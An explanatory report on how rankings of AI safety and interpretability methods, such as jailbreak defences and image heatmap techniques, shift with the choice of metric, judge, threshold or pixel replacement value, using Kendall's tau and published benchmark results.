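# How sensitive rankings of AI safety methods are to the choice of metric

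## How a ranking depends on its metric

AI safety researchers develop methods for making AI systems less dangerous or easier to understand. One method might stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, while another might mark the parts of a photograph that led an image classifier to its label. Several groups usually propose methods for the same task, then compare them by scoring them all on one test and ranking the results. The ranking depends on the metric, which is the way the test is scored, as well as on the methods themselves. If two reasonable metrics put different methods first, a claim that one of those methods is best holds under only one of the metrics.

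### How researchers make a ranking

Suppose a firm wants to protect its chatbot against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The firm has four candidate defences, A, B, C and D. It collects test items, say 200 harmful requests wrapped in known jailbreaks, and sends them all to the chatbot under each defence. A judge, which may be a person but is more often a keyword list or another language model, labels each response as harmful or not. For each defence, the firm calculates the attack success rate, which is the share of the 200 responses labelled harmful. It then ranks the defences from lowest rate to highest.

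The metric is the rule that turns a method's outputs into a score, including all its settings, such as the choice of judge, the judge's instructions and the number of attempts the attacker gets. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats the metric as one of four parts of a benchmark, along with a problem, a standard dataset and a public leaderboard.

People mostly act on leaderboard rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an "iron rule" of machine learning, that researchers justify a new algorithm by showing that it beats the current best on a relevant benchmark. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations choose models from rankings and funding bodies use them to judge progress. Safety scores also appear in developers' published safety reports and independent auditors' recommendations, according to *Safety Benchmarks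 as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). A developer with room for one defence installs the top-ranked one, whether it leads by ten points or a tenth of a point. Later researchers also tend to build on the winner, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warned that the choice of tasks can therefore favour some kinds of model and hold back others.

One scientific argument for caring about rankings more than scores is that rankings can be more stable. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that image classifiers keep roughly the same order when researchers test them on a different set of images, even though their accuracy changes considerably. It calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. However, those tests changed the images and kept the same kind of scoring, in which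 an answer was right if it matched the label. Safety researchers often have no such label, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that in many cases there is no objective way to settle whether a response is "unsafe". The essay also says that on benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders. This can happen if, for instance, the ranking is based on how many rivals a model beats on each task, and one leader beats the added models more consistently than the other does.

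### How far two orders agree

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of methods and check whether both rankings put the pair the same way round. With *C* pairs the same way round, *D* pairs the opposite way round and *n* methods in all,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

τ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and 0 on average for unrelated orders. Without ties, the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently is (1 − τ)/2, which is often easier to interpret. When methods tie, researchers generally use the variant tau-b. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives it as the same numerator over √((*n*₀ − *n*₁)(*n*₀ − *n*₂)), where *n*₀ is the number of pairs and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings.

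Spearman's rho starts from positions. If *d* is the difference between a method's places in the two rankings, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Squaring *d* makes one long move count for more than several short ones.

Suppose one metric ranks the firm's defences A, B, C, D, and a second metric ranks them in one of the orders below.

| Order under the second metric | Pairs kept | Pairs swapped | Tau | Rho | Winner |
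|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | A |
| B, A, C, D | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | B |
| A, D, C, B | 3 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 | A |
| B, C, D, A | 3 | 3 | 0.00 | −0.20 | B |

Four methods make six pairs, so swapping two adjacent methods always gives tau = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the new order is A, C, B, D, the firm still installs A, but if it is B, A, C, D, the firm installs B. Both coefficients are the same in these two cases. In the third row, tau is zero, which would suggest that the metrics are unrelated, yet the winner is the same.

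Kendall's tau between two rankings can be high even when they disagree about the best method, especially when the rankings are long. If two metrics rank ten methods identically except that the top two are swapped, tau is 43/45, or 0.96. With twenty methods, it is 0.99. A paper that reports such a figure as proof that its conclusions are robust may therefore have a best method that depends on the metric.

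In an early use of tau to compare scoring methods, *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* ranked 41 question-answering systems from a 1999 competition with an automatic scorer and compared the result with the official ranking from human judges. Tau was 0.920, which is close agreement for many purposes. But roughly 33 of the 820 pairs of systems had swapped order, and tau doesn't show whether the best system was in any of those pairs.

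A pattern like the one in the second row of the table occurs in practice. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) compared metrics for detecting anomalies in time series, such as a fault in a stream of sensor readings. Among the metrics that passed its stress tests, the average tau was 0.78, but the top-ranked detector still depended on the metric in 63% of the series. That percentage is rough because the study had only six detectors, but it suggests that an average tau of 0.78 is not good evidence that metrics agree on the best detector.

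Weighted versions of tau, such as the one in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014), are a partial remedy because they penalize a swap near the top more than one near the bottom. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common weighting in which places are numbered from 0 at the top, place *r* has the value 1/(*r* + 1), and each pair's weight is the sum of its members' values in both rankings. With this weighting, tau for the four defences is 0.73 after swapping B and C and 0.52 after swapping A and B. But the weights are themselves a choice, and *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) warns that weighted coefficients need not average zero for unrelated rankings, so they should not be read on the ordinary scale. Reporting the winner under each metric alongside plain tau is simpler and probably more useful.

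### What can change the order

A ranking can change by chance, or because researchers measure a different construct, score the same construct with a different procedure, or change a setting within one procedure. These causes call for different responses, but papers often don't distinguish them.

A construct is the property that a metric is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things such as income or education. Each choice brings in assumptions. Even measuring height takes some decisions, such as whether to include shoes, but people broadly agree on what height is. They don't agree on what fairness is, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that many seemingly technical disputes over fairness formulas are really about what the word means. Safety has the same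 difficulty. A defence that blocks every message correctly ranks first if a firm only wants its chatbot to resist jailbreaks, and correctly ranks last if the firm also wants it to answer ordinary questions.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) separates "conceptual debates", about whether a definition captures what people care about, from "operational" ones, about whether the instrument measures what was defined. More data cannot settle a conceptual debate, and such debates are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and judged that 47.8% of the definitions it found were contested, giving "harmlessness" as an example.

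The scoring procedure is the set of steps that turn the construct into a number, and two teams can agree on the construct but choose different steps. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both test whether a model can rate the severity of a software vulnerability and name the group behind an attack. The tau-b between their rankings of the same ten models was only 0.29 for vulnerabilities and 0.24 for attackers. Ignoring ties, this means that the benchmarks ordered more than a third of the model pairs differently on each task. They have incompatible rules for extracting the answer from a model's response and for handling aliases, which matters when one hacking group has several names. The paper shows that the disagreement coincides with these scoring differences, but not that they caused all of it. Chouldechova,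 Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss the same measurement questions for attack success rates in *Comparison requires valid measurement*.

Changing one setting within a procedure, such as a threshold or a prompt format, can change a ranking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its model rankings with those from HELM, an established evaluation suite. On four benchmarks, the scorer counted an answer as right only if its text exactly matched a label. HELM's prompts included worked examples, and the paper's did not. The average rho between the two sets of rankings was 0.25 on those four benchmarks and 0.74 on the other ten. The likely reason is that a model without examples may know the answer but phrase it in a way that the exact match rejects. The averages are coarse because the comparison covered three models, for which rho can take only four values if there are no ties,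 but the lower agreement on the exact-match benchmarks is believable.

Chance can change a ranking even when the metric stays the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise from data noise. Prediction noise arises because a language model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Data noise arises because the test contains only a sample of the questions its designers could have used. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and each gives the same answers on every run. B is still not reliably better, because a score near 50 out of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions over different draws of the test, so a gap of two could easily arise by chance.

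Comparing two models question by question on the same test makes smaller differences detectable, because both face equally hard questions. Averaging over repeated answers also helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for a naive comparison to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Using both methods lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

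Many published leads are smaller than that. Xu and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-engineering tasks, when two of its 173 entries were tied for first place at 79.2%. They re-ranked all the entries on each of 5,000 random samples of the tasks. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. The method put 13 entries in a top tier whose order the test could not determine. Each sample was smaller than the full test, which probably exaggerates the changes in rank slightly where entries really differ, but not enough to hide a sole winner. Ranks in the middle of a table can be even less stable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight models, and the middle four kept their exact places in only 27% to 48% of resamples. Few benchmark papers would show this instability, because only 16.0% of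 those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

A larger test reduces data noise but does not resolve disagreement between metrics. Researchers therefore need to rule out chance before they attribute a reversal to the metric. Khan and Hadfield-Menell partly did this when they compared five scoring procedures. They generated each response once and scored the same text with all five, so the differences between scorers could not come from rerunning the model. Resampling the test items as well would show whether a reversal depends on a handful of them.

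Whichever of these causes applies, two methods swap places only if the gap between them shifts in favour of the trailing method by more than the original lead. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) states this condition for pairs of methods in biology. If A leads B by 3 points and a new judge moves the gap 5 points in B's favour, B wins by 2; if the judge moves it by only 2, A stays first. A stricter judge who takes ten points off every method leaves the ranking unchanged. A reversal therefore requires a metric that affects the methods differently, and methods with close scores are the most likely to swap. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports this pattern after rewording a judge's instructions, with the safest and least safe models keeping their places and some of those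 in between swapping.

The cases below concern image heatmaps (scored in two ways), jailbreak attacks, harm benchmarks, methods for making a model forget, tools for interpreting a model's internal activations, models' written reasoning, and robot controllers. If two metrics reverse a ranking, that does not by itself show which metric is wrong, because they may measure different things. If they are meant to measure the same thing, choosing between them requires a case where the answer is known independently, such as a model that researchers built to have the property in question.

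## Image heatmaps scored against marked objects: the pointing game and IoU

A heatmap is meant to show how important each pixel of an image was to a classifier's decision. If a hospital's software labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", a radiologist can check the heatmap to see whether the label came from the lungs or from something irrelevant at the edge of the film. The many methods for making heatmaps can give quite different results for the same decision. One common way to compare them is to have people mark the relevant object in each image and then measure how well each heatmap matches the marks. The pointing game and intersection over union (IoU) both measure this match, but they can rank different methods first even when the images, heatmaps and marks are the same.

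### How the two metrics work

The pointing game uses only the hottest pixel of each heatmap. Let *E*ᵢ(*p*) be the heatmap's value at pixel *p* of image *i*, let *A*ᵢ be the set of pixels that people marked as the object, and let *N* be the number of images. The score is

$$\text{PG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_p E_i(p)\in A_i\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the hottest pixel lies inside the object (a hit) and 0 if it lies outside (a miss), so the score is the share of hits. Some papers call this score the hit rate.

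IoU uses the heatmap's whole shape. The researcher picks a threshold θ and keeps the set *B*ᵢ of pixels whose value exceeds it. Then

$$\text{IoU}_i = \frac{|B_i\cap A_i|}{|B_i\cup A_i|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both the kept region and the object, divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Mean IoU is the average over all images.

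Suppose an image is a grid of 100 cells, and the object takes up 20 of them. At a threshold of 0.5, heatmap A marks two cells, both inside the object. Heatmap B marks 18 of the object's cells and six others, and its hottest cell is one of those six. A scores higher on the pointing game, and B scores higher on IoU. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.2, A marks 18 object cells and two others, while B marks all 20 object cells and 20 others. A now scores higher on IoU too.

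| Heatmap | Pointing game | IoU at threshold 0.5 | IoU at threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hit | 2/20 = 0.10 | 18/22 = 0.82 |
| B | Miss | 18/26 = 0.69 | 20/40 = 0.50 |

Lowering the threshold reverses the ranking of the two heatmaps under IoU, although neither heatmap has changed. The pointing game has no threshold, so its result stays the same.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows gaps this wide on real images. One heatmap for fluid around the lungs scores a hit even though its IoU with the radiologists' outline is only 0.078. In another example, a radiologist's outline of an enlarged area in the middle of the chest has an IoU of 0.682 but scores a miss, because the single point chosen to represent it fell outside the reference outline.

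In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran the pointing game using a public implementation with a default tolerance of 15 pixels, which counts a near miss as a hit. For an object 30 pixels square, this nearly quadruples the area in which the heatmap's peak can land and still score. For IoU, they tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and used the best one for each heatmap method. That seems fairer than one fixed threshold, because methods spread their values differently, but it shows each method at its best rather than as a user would normally see it.

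Annotators can mark objects with boxes or outlines. If a leaning bottle fills 40% of the box around it, a heatmap that traces the bottle perfectly has an IoU of 1 against an outline and 0.40 against the box. The box makes the pointing game easier, since the heatmap's peak can land in the background beside the bottle and still count. Large objects make it easier to score well on both metrics. When an object fills 60% of the image, a randomly chosen pixel is a hit 60% of the time, and a heatmap that marks the whole image has an IoU of 0.60.

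Researchers must also choose how to score a heatmap when the evidence is in several places, because the heatmap's peak can be in only one of them. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021) defines a version of the pointing game for multiple targets. Under that version, the paper's own heatmap method beat others, including Grad-CAM, by an average of 27% on chest X-rays. The definition may well be sensible, but the lead would be more convincing on a metric that someone else had designed.

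### Whether the order of methods changes

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful recent data. It scores six heatmap methods for two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on eight datasets that range from photographs of pets and street scenes to CT scans of tumours and X-rays of luggage.

Occlusion hides one patch of the image at a time, RISE hides parts of it with many random masks, and both record how the classifier's output changes. Integrated Gradients and InputXGradient calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, which tends to give a speckled map. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ work from a late layer of the network, where the image has been reduced to a small grid, so their maps show smooth, coarse blobs.

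The following results for ResNet-18 are averages of the published scores over the eight datasets. The last column is the insertion score, which measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as the pixels ranked most important are added to a blank image.

| Method | Mean IoU | Pointing game | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.306 (1st) | 0.362 (2nd) | 0.727 (1st) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.294 (2nd) | 0.289 (6th) | 0.546 (5th) |
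| InputXGradient | 0.291 (3rd) | 0.344 (5th) | 0.529 (6th) |
| Occlusion | 0.261 (4th) | 0.366 (1st) | 0.674 (2nd) |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.236 (5th) | 0.344 (4th) | 0.657 (3rd) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.229 (6th) | 0.358 (3rd) | 0.650 (4th) |

IoU and the pointing game order nine of the 15 pairs of methods differently, so Kendall's tau is −0.20. With VGG-19, IoU gives the same order as with ResNet-18. The pointing game ranks the methods RISE, Occlusion, Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM, InputXGradient, Integrated Gradients, and its tau with IoU is 0.07. The insertion order for VGG-19 is RISE, Occlusion, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, InputXGradient, Integrated Gradients. The pointing game agrees better with the insertion score than with IoU, even though IoU uses the same human marks and the insertion score uses none.

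RISE does well on both metrics. Occlusion beats it in the pointing game on ResNet-18 by 0.004, which is too little to matter. But a researcher choosing between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM would pick Integrated Gradients by IoU and Grad-CAM by the pointing game, on both classifiers.

The likely reason is speckle. Bright pixels scattered over the right region can give a respectable overlap, but a single stray pixel outside it causes a miss if it is the brightest. Nguyen and colleagues dropped Integrated Gradients after a pilot study because its maps were too noisy for their participants to use. Saporta and colleagues smoothed its maps before calculating IoU but not before the pointing game, reasoning that noise doesn't matter when only the maximum is used. That seems doubtful, since noise can move the maximum. Their two scores also come from different versions of the same heatmap.

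With ResNet-18, Integrated Gradients ranks second by average IoU because of two of the eight datasets, on which the gaps between methods are large. It is first on a dataset of men and women and second on one of natural and urban scenes, far ahead of Grad-CAM on both. On each of the other six datasets it is fourth.

Another way to combine the datasets is to rank the methods within each one and then average the ranks. For ResNet-18, the order by IoU is then RISE, Occlusion, InputXGradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM. The order by pointing game is RISE, Occlusion, InputXGradient, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients. The top three are identical, and tau rises from −0.20 to 0.60. For VGG-19 it rises from 0.07 to 0.69. Much of the apparent conflict between the metrics therefore comes from how the datasets are combined. The main remaining difference is that Integrated Gradients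 still drops from fourth by IoU to last by pointing game on both classifiers.

Averaging ranks also has a drawback, because it treats tiny and huge leads alike, and some of the leads in these data are tiny. On the pancreas dataset, RISE leads Occlusion by 0.006 in the pointing game. The test set has about 54 scans (15% of 361), so that lead is smaller than the difference a single image would make.

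Zhang and colleagues conclude that RISE and Grad-CAM are "the most reliable across the board". Their scores support this for RISE, but Grad-CAM has the lowest mean IoU of the six methods on six of the eight datasets, with either classifier. Grad-CAM does much better in the pointing game, where it ranks third on average with ResNet-18.

They also checked whether the metrics agree by calculating the correlation between them separately for each heatmap method. For IoU and the pointing game, the correlation was highest for Integrated Gradients, at 0.85 with ResNet-18, even though this method's rank differs most between the two metrics. This is possible because a correlation within one method shows only that maps scoring higher on one metric tend to score higher on the other. All of the method's maps could still score below another method's in the pointing game. Checking whether two metrics rank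 methods alike requires comparing the methods with each other.

In an older comparison by Saporta and colleagues, Grad-CAM applied to a classifier called DenseNet121 was generally the best combination under both IoU and hit rate. They tested Grad-CAM and six other methods, including Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion, on chest X-rays. They scored the heatmaps against two radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, on a test set of 668 X-rays.

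The comparison between heatmaps and radiologists depended on the metric. Three more radiologists marked the same X-rays, and the study scored their marks against those of the first two, as it had done for the heatmaps. By IoU, Grad-CAM was significantly worse than these radiologists on five of the ten findings and significantly better on two, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). By hit rate, it was significantly worse on seven and significantly better on none. Someone who saw only the IoU results could report that Grad-CAM locates two conditions better than radiologists do, but the hit-rate results don't support that claim.

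Changing the threshold made less difference. The main analysis used an automatic rule that separates bright pixels from dark ones. A second analysis used, for each finding, the threshold that gave the best IoU on separate images. Each analysis gave two wins for the heatmap, five losses and three unclear results.

Disagreement among radiologists about where a finding ends may partly explain those two wins. Their highest mean IoU against the reference outlines was only 0.720, for enlarged hearts, yet their hit rate was above 0.9 for four findings. They often agreed on where the problem was but drew its edge differently, which lowers the human IoU that the heatmap has to beat.

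By mean IoU, Grad-CAM ranked first among seven methods on the chest X-rays but last among six in Saliency-Bench. The two studies used different images, classifiers and heatmap processing, so both results could be correct, but they show that the best method by IoU in one setup may not be the best in another. Grad-CAM has also lost its lead on the chest X-rays. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean hit rate of 0.485 on the same dataset for a new kind of classifier that produces its own heatmap, against 0.376 for Grad-CAM on a conventional classifier.

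### Whether a better score means a more useful heatmap

Nguyen and colleagues tested which of the two metrics better predicts whether a heatmap helps people, which matters if the metrics disagree. Their 320 participants, all members of the public, each saw a series of images with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Some also saw a heatmap. About half of the participants worked on ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects and animals, and the rest on images of 120 dog breeds.

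The study tested two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of an image that best preserves the classifier's confidence. For 150 correctly labelled images from each collection, it compared each heatmap's scores with the accuracy of the people who had used it. Besides the pointing game and IoU, the study included a localization score, which draws a box around the thresholded heatmap and counts a success if the box's IoU with the human box exceeds 0.5.

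For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for the localization score. Even the highest of these accounts for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy. For every other combination of heatmap method and image collection, the correlations were close to zero, between −0.12 and 0.07. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap barely overlapped the object.

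This result has three limitations. As few as two people saw each combination of image and heatmap, so the accuracy for any one image is a very rough estimate, which pulls correlations towards zero. The classifier was also right on all of these images, so the correct answer was always to accept the label, and most people can recognise an everyday object without a heatmap. Finally, the correlations compare images within one method, so they don't directly test whether the metrics put the methods in the right order. Even so, the result gives almost no support for using either score as a stand-in for usefulness.

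Ranking the heatmaps by people's accuracy doesn't give a stable order either. On ImageNet, average accuracy was 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation and 72.6% with Grad-CAM, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the dogs, it was 56.7% with Extremal Perturbation and 60.6% with Grad-CAM, and people using Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people who saw only the classifier's confidence.

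Nguyen and colleagues also included a decoy heatmap, made by a program that highlights the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier whose label people were judging. Its users scored 72.1% on ImageNet, which was not significantly different from the scores of people using the two real methods.

### The objection that both metrics reward the wrong thing

The decoy points to a problem with both formulas, which compare a heatmap with human marks and don't include the classifier. A program that always outlines the main object would get a perfect score on both metrics while revealing nothing about how the classifier works.

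These metrics can also score an unfaithful heatmap above a faithful one. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A faithful heatmap would highlight the water, so it would score a miss in the pointing game and have an IoU near zero. A heatmap that wrongly highlighted the boat would score well and reassure a user who ought to be worried. Wienholt and colleagues argue similarly that a heatmap that correctly outlines the disease on an X-ray is a poor explanation if the classifier relied on something else. They cite a network that detected pneumonia partly from the "L" and "R" markers that label the patient's left and right sides. Finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to make heatmaps, and these metrics are most misleading when a classifier uses one.

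As Saporta and colleagues point out, a low score can therefore mean that the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image, that the heatmap misrepresents what the classifier relies on, or both. Comparing several methods on one classifier removes some of the ambiguity, because the classifier's faults are the same for all of them. But the ranking still isn't fair, since a method that highlights prominent objects regardless of the classifier has an advantage.

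The classifier in *MedicalPatchNet* gives some idea of how much of the problem lies with classifiers. It cuts each X-ray into an 8 × 8 grid of patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores to reach its decision. Its heatmap displays those patch scores, so there is little room for error in showing which patches mattered. The heatmap's peak still falls outside the radiologists' outline about half the time. Some of those misses are probably due to the coarseness of the patches, but others presumably occur because the classifier's strongest evidence really was somewhere else, and the pointing game counts these as failures even though the heatmap shows that evidence correctly.

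One way around this is to build a test whose right answer doesn't depend on human marks. Rao (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged several images in a grid and gave each one a separate output that the other images could not influence. If a heatmap for one output highlights a neighbouring image, it is certainly wrong. Integrated Gradients performed well in this work once its maps had been smoothed, which fits the suspicion that speckle caused much of its poor performance in the pointing game. However, the test can't show whether a heatmap highlights the right pixels within an image.

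The main reply to the objection is that some users want the object located and don't much care how the classifier reached its decision. Saporta and colleagues note that many large vendors of chest X-ray software use localization methods to show doctors where a suspected problem is, and that heatmaps also help people annotate new datasets. Agreement with a radiologist's outline is a reasonable measure of success for these purposes, though the most suitable metric depends on the task. A high hit rate works well for a doctor who needs to know where to look, even if the highlighted area is the wrong size. Someone who wants to measure a tumour, or to turn heatmaps into outlines for training another system, needs a high IoU.

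## Image heatmaps scored by deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion and insertion scores need no human marks. They remove or add pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and measure how the classifier's output changes. For the classifier that recognises boats by the water, a heatmap that highlights the water now does well, because covering the water lowers the classifier's score for "boat". Researchers call this agreement between heatmap and classifier "faithfulness", and deletion and insertion are among the most common ways to measure it.

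A classifier needs a value at every position, so "deleting" a pixel means replacing it with something else, such as black, an average colour or noise. This replacement value is a setting of the metric, and changing it can change which heatmap scores best.

### How the two scores work

The team that developed the RISE heatmap method introduced both scores in 2018. To calculate the deletion score for one image, a researcher:

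1. sorts the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap;
2. swaps the most important pixels for the replacement value, often a few hundred at a time;
3. records the classifier's probability for the original class after each step;
4. takes the area under the resulting curve, which is the average probability over all the steps.

Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the original pixels, again with the most important first. Let *x* be the image, *b* the image of replacement values, *S*ₖ the *k* most important of the *N* pixels, and *f* the class probability. Then

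$$\text{Deletion}=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} f(x\text{ with }S_k\text{ taken from }b)$$

$$\text{Insertion}=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} f(b\text{ with }S_k\text{ taken from }x)$$

A good heatmap has a low deletion score, because the probability drops early, and a high insertion score, because the probability recovers early. Both scores depend only on how the heatmap orders the pixels, so doubling every value in it doesn't change either score.

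The two scores can disagree even with the same replacement value. Suppose a photograph of a dog has three parts. The head alone gives a probability of 0.5, while the torso or the legs alone give 0.1. Head and torso together give 1, head and legs 0.5, and torso and legs 0.8. A heatmap that ranks the head first, then the torso, then the legs has an insertion score of 0.63 and a deletion score of 0.48. A heatmap that ranks the torso first, then the head, then the legs scores 0.53 and 0.40. The head-first heatmap does better on insertion because the head gives the highest probability of any single part, but worse on deletion because removing the head lowers the probability less than removing the torso does.

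### The best order depends on the replacement value

A model with two features shows the effect of the replacement value. Let the score be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with features *x* = (4, 3) and weights *w* = (1, 1.2). The intact input then scores 4 + 3.6 = 7.6. Replacing feature *i* by *b*ᵢ lowers the score by *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ). The best deletion order starts with the feature that gives the largest drop, so the order can depend on *b*.

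| Replacement values | Feature deleted first | Score after each step | Average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 7.6, 3.6, 0 | 3.73 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 7.6, 4.0, 0 | 3.87 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 7.6, 6.6, 3.0 | 5.73 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 7.6, 4.0, 3.0 | 4.87 |

A heatmap that ranks feature 1 first scores better than one that ranks feature 2 first when the replacement values are zeros, but worse when they are (3, 0). The values (3, 0) could be the two features' averages over a dataset, in which case a value of 4 for feature 1 is not unusual and replacing it changes little. Using the same shade for every pixel doesn't avoid the problem. If the second weight were 1.5, replacing each feature by 0 would lower the score by 4 for feature 1 and 4.5 for feature 2, but replacing each by 2 would lower it by 2 and 1.5. Neither order is wrong, because a feature's importance depends on the value that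 replaces it.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) gives two propositions on which heatmap methods are best for a linear model like this one. One is that, when features are replaced by zero, the best methods are those that order features by weight times value, which for a linear model include Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients. This is correct, although the proof drops a minus sign.

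The other proposition states that when the replacement adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted feature, the best methods are Saliency, which uses the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Both order features by weight alone. The stated conclusion is backwards, because lower scores are better and the noise, which averages 0.5, raises the score by half the feature's weight on average. In the example, starting with feature 2, as Saliency would, gives average scores of 7.6, 8.2 and 8.7, while starting with feature 1 gives 7.6, 8.1 and 8.7. Saliency's order is the worst possible under this replacement. The table still supports the broader claim that the best method depends on the replacement value, but the proposition doesn't show that noise favours Saliency.

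### Whether rankings change on real classifiers

Picard and colleagues also scored more than 15 heatmap methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs and 11 different pixel replacements. These included black, the average or median colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image itself, a random colour, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image with some of its frequency content scrambled. The deletion ranking changed so much between replacements that they consider the score unreliable for comparing methods. The insertion ranking was much more stable. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, deletion was just as unreliable and insertion was somewhat less stable than on ResNet50.

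More recent results are less alarming for deletion. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) publishes separate scores for black, average-colour and blurred replacements. It compares eight existing methods with two versions of its own method, AHA, on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which cut the image into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide. The published scores give the following values of Kendall's tau between the rankings under black and blurred replacement.

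| Classifier | Tau for deletion | Tau for insertion | Insertion winner, black | Insertion winner, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.96 | 0.96 | AHA, refined | AHA, refined |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.91 | 0.73 | TIS | AHA, refined |

The refined version of AHA ranks first on deletion in every case. On ViT-B/32, it ranks third on insertion with black replacement, behind TIS, which removes subsets of patches and observes the effect. With blur replacement, it ranks first on insertion by a clear margin, at 0.699 against 0.673. Insertion is therefore less stable than deletion on this classifier, the opposite of what Picard and colleagues found.

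The difference is probably due partly to the replacements tested. Black, average colour and blur are fairly smooth, whereas Picard and colleagues also used noise and scrambled images, which affect a classifier in other ways. The heatmap methods differed too, and AHA's lead on deletion is large enough that a moderate change would not eliminate it. Papers that claim a ranking is robust to the replacement value should therefore list the values they tested.

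### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

Picard and colleagues argue that insertion's stability on ResNet50 is misleading. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, which is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. For each altered image, they measured the distance between the classifier's internal response and the closest response to a training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was still far from normal. Deletion starts with the intact photograph, and most of its score comes from the early steps, while the image still looks fairly natural.

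Insertion may therefore give the highest score to whichever heatmap makes the image look normal again in the fewest steps. The ranking could then stay the same under many replacement values without showing which pixels the classifier uses on ordinary photographs. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence shows only where the score accumulates. Showing that the ranking is wrong would require a classifier whose important pixels are already known.

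A good replacement value should remove the information in a pixel while leaving an image that the classifier can process normally. None of the existing values that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and those that removed more information generally made the image less natural. Some values also added information. When the researchers gave ResNet50 images made entirely of replacement values, it assigned most of them to a class with high confidence, so a classifier may treat a plain or noisy square as evidence for a class even if the square looks empty to a person.

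Filling the gap with a generative image model makes the image look more natural but can restore the feature that was deleted. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful heatmap highlights the snow. But when the researcher deletes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the landscape. The classifier's score barely changes, so the faithful heatmap is rated poorly. Picard and colleagues also show two different deletion patterns that lead to nearly the same filled-in image, so the heatmaps that produced those patterns would receive almost equal scores.

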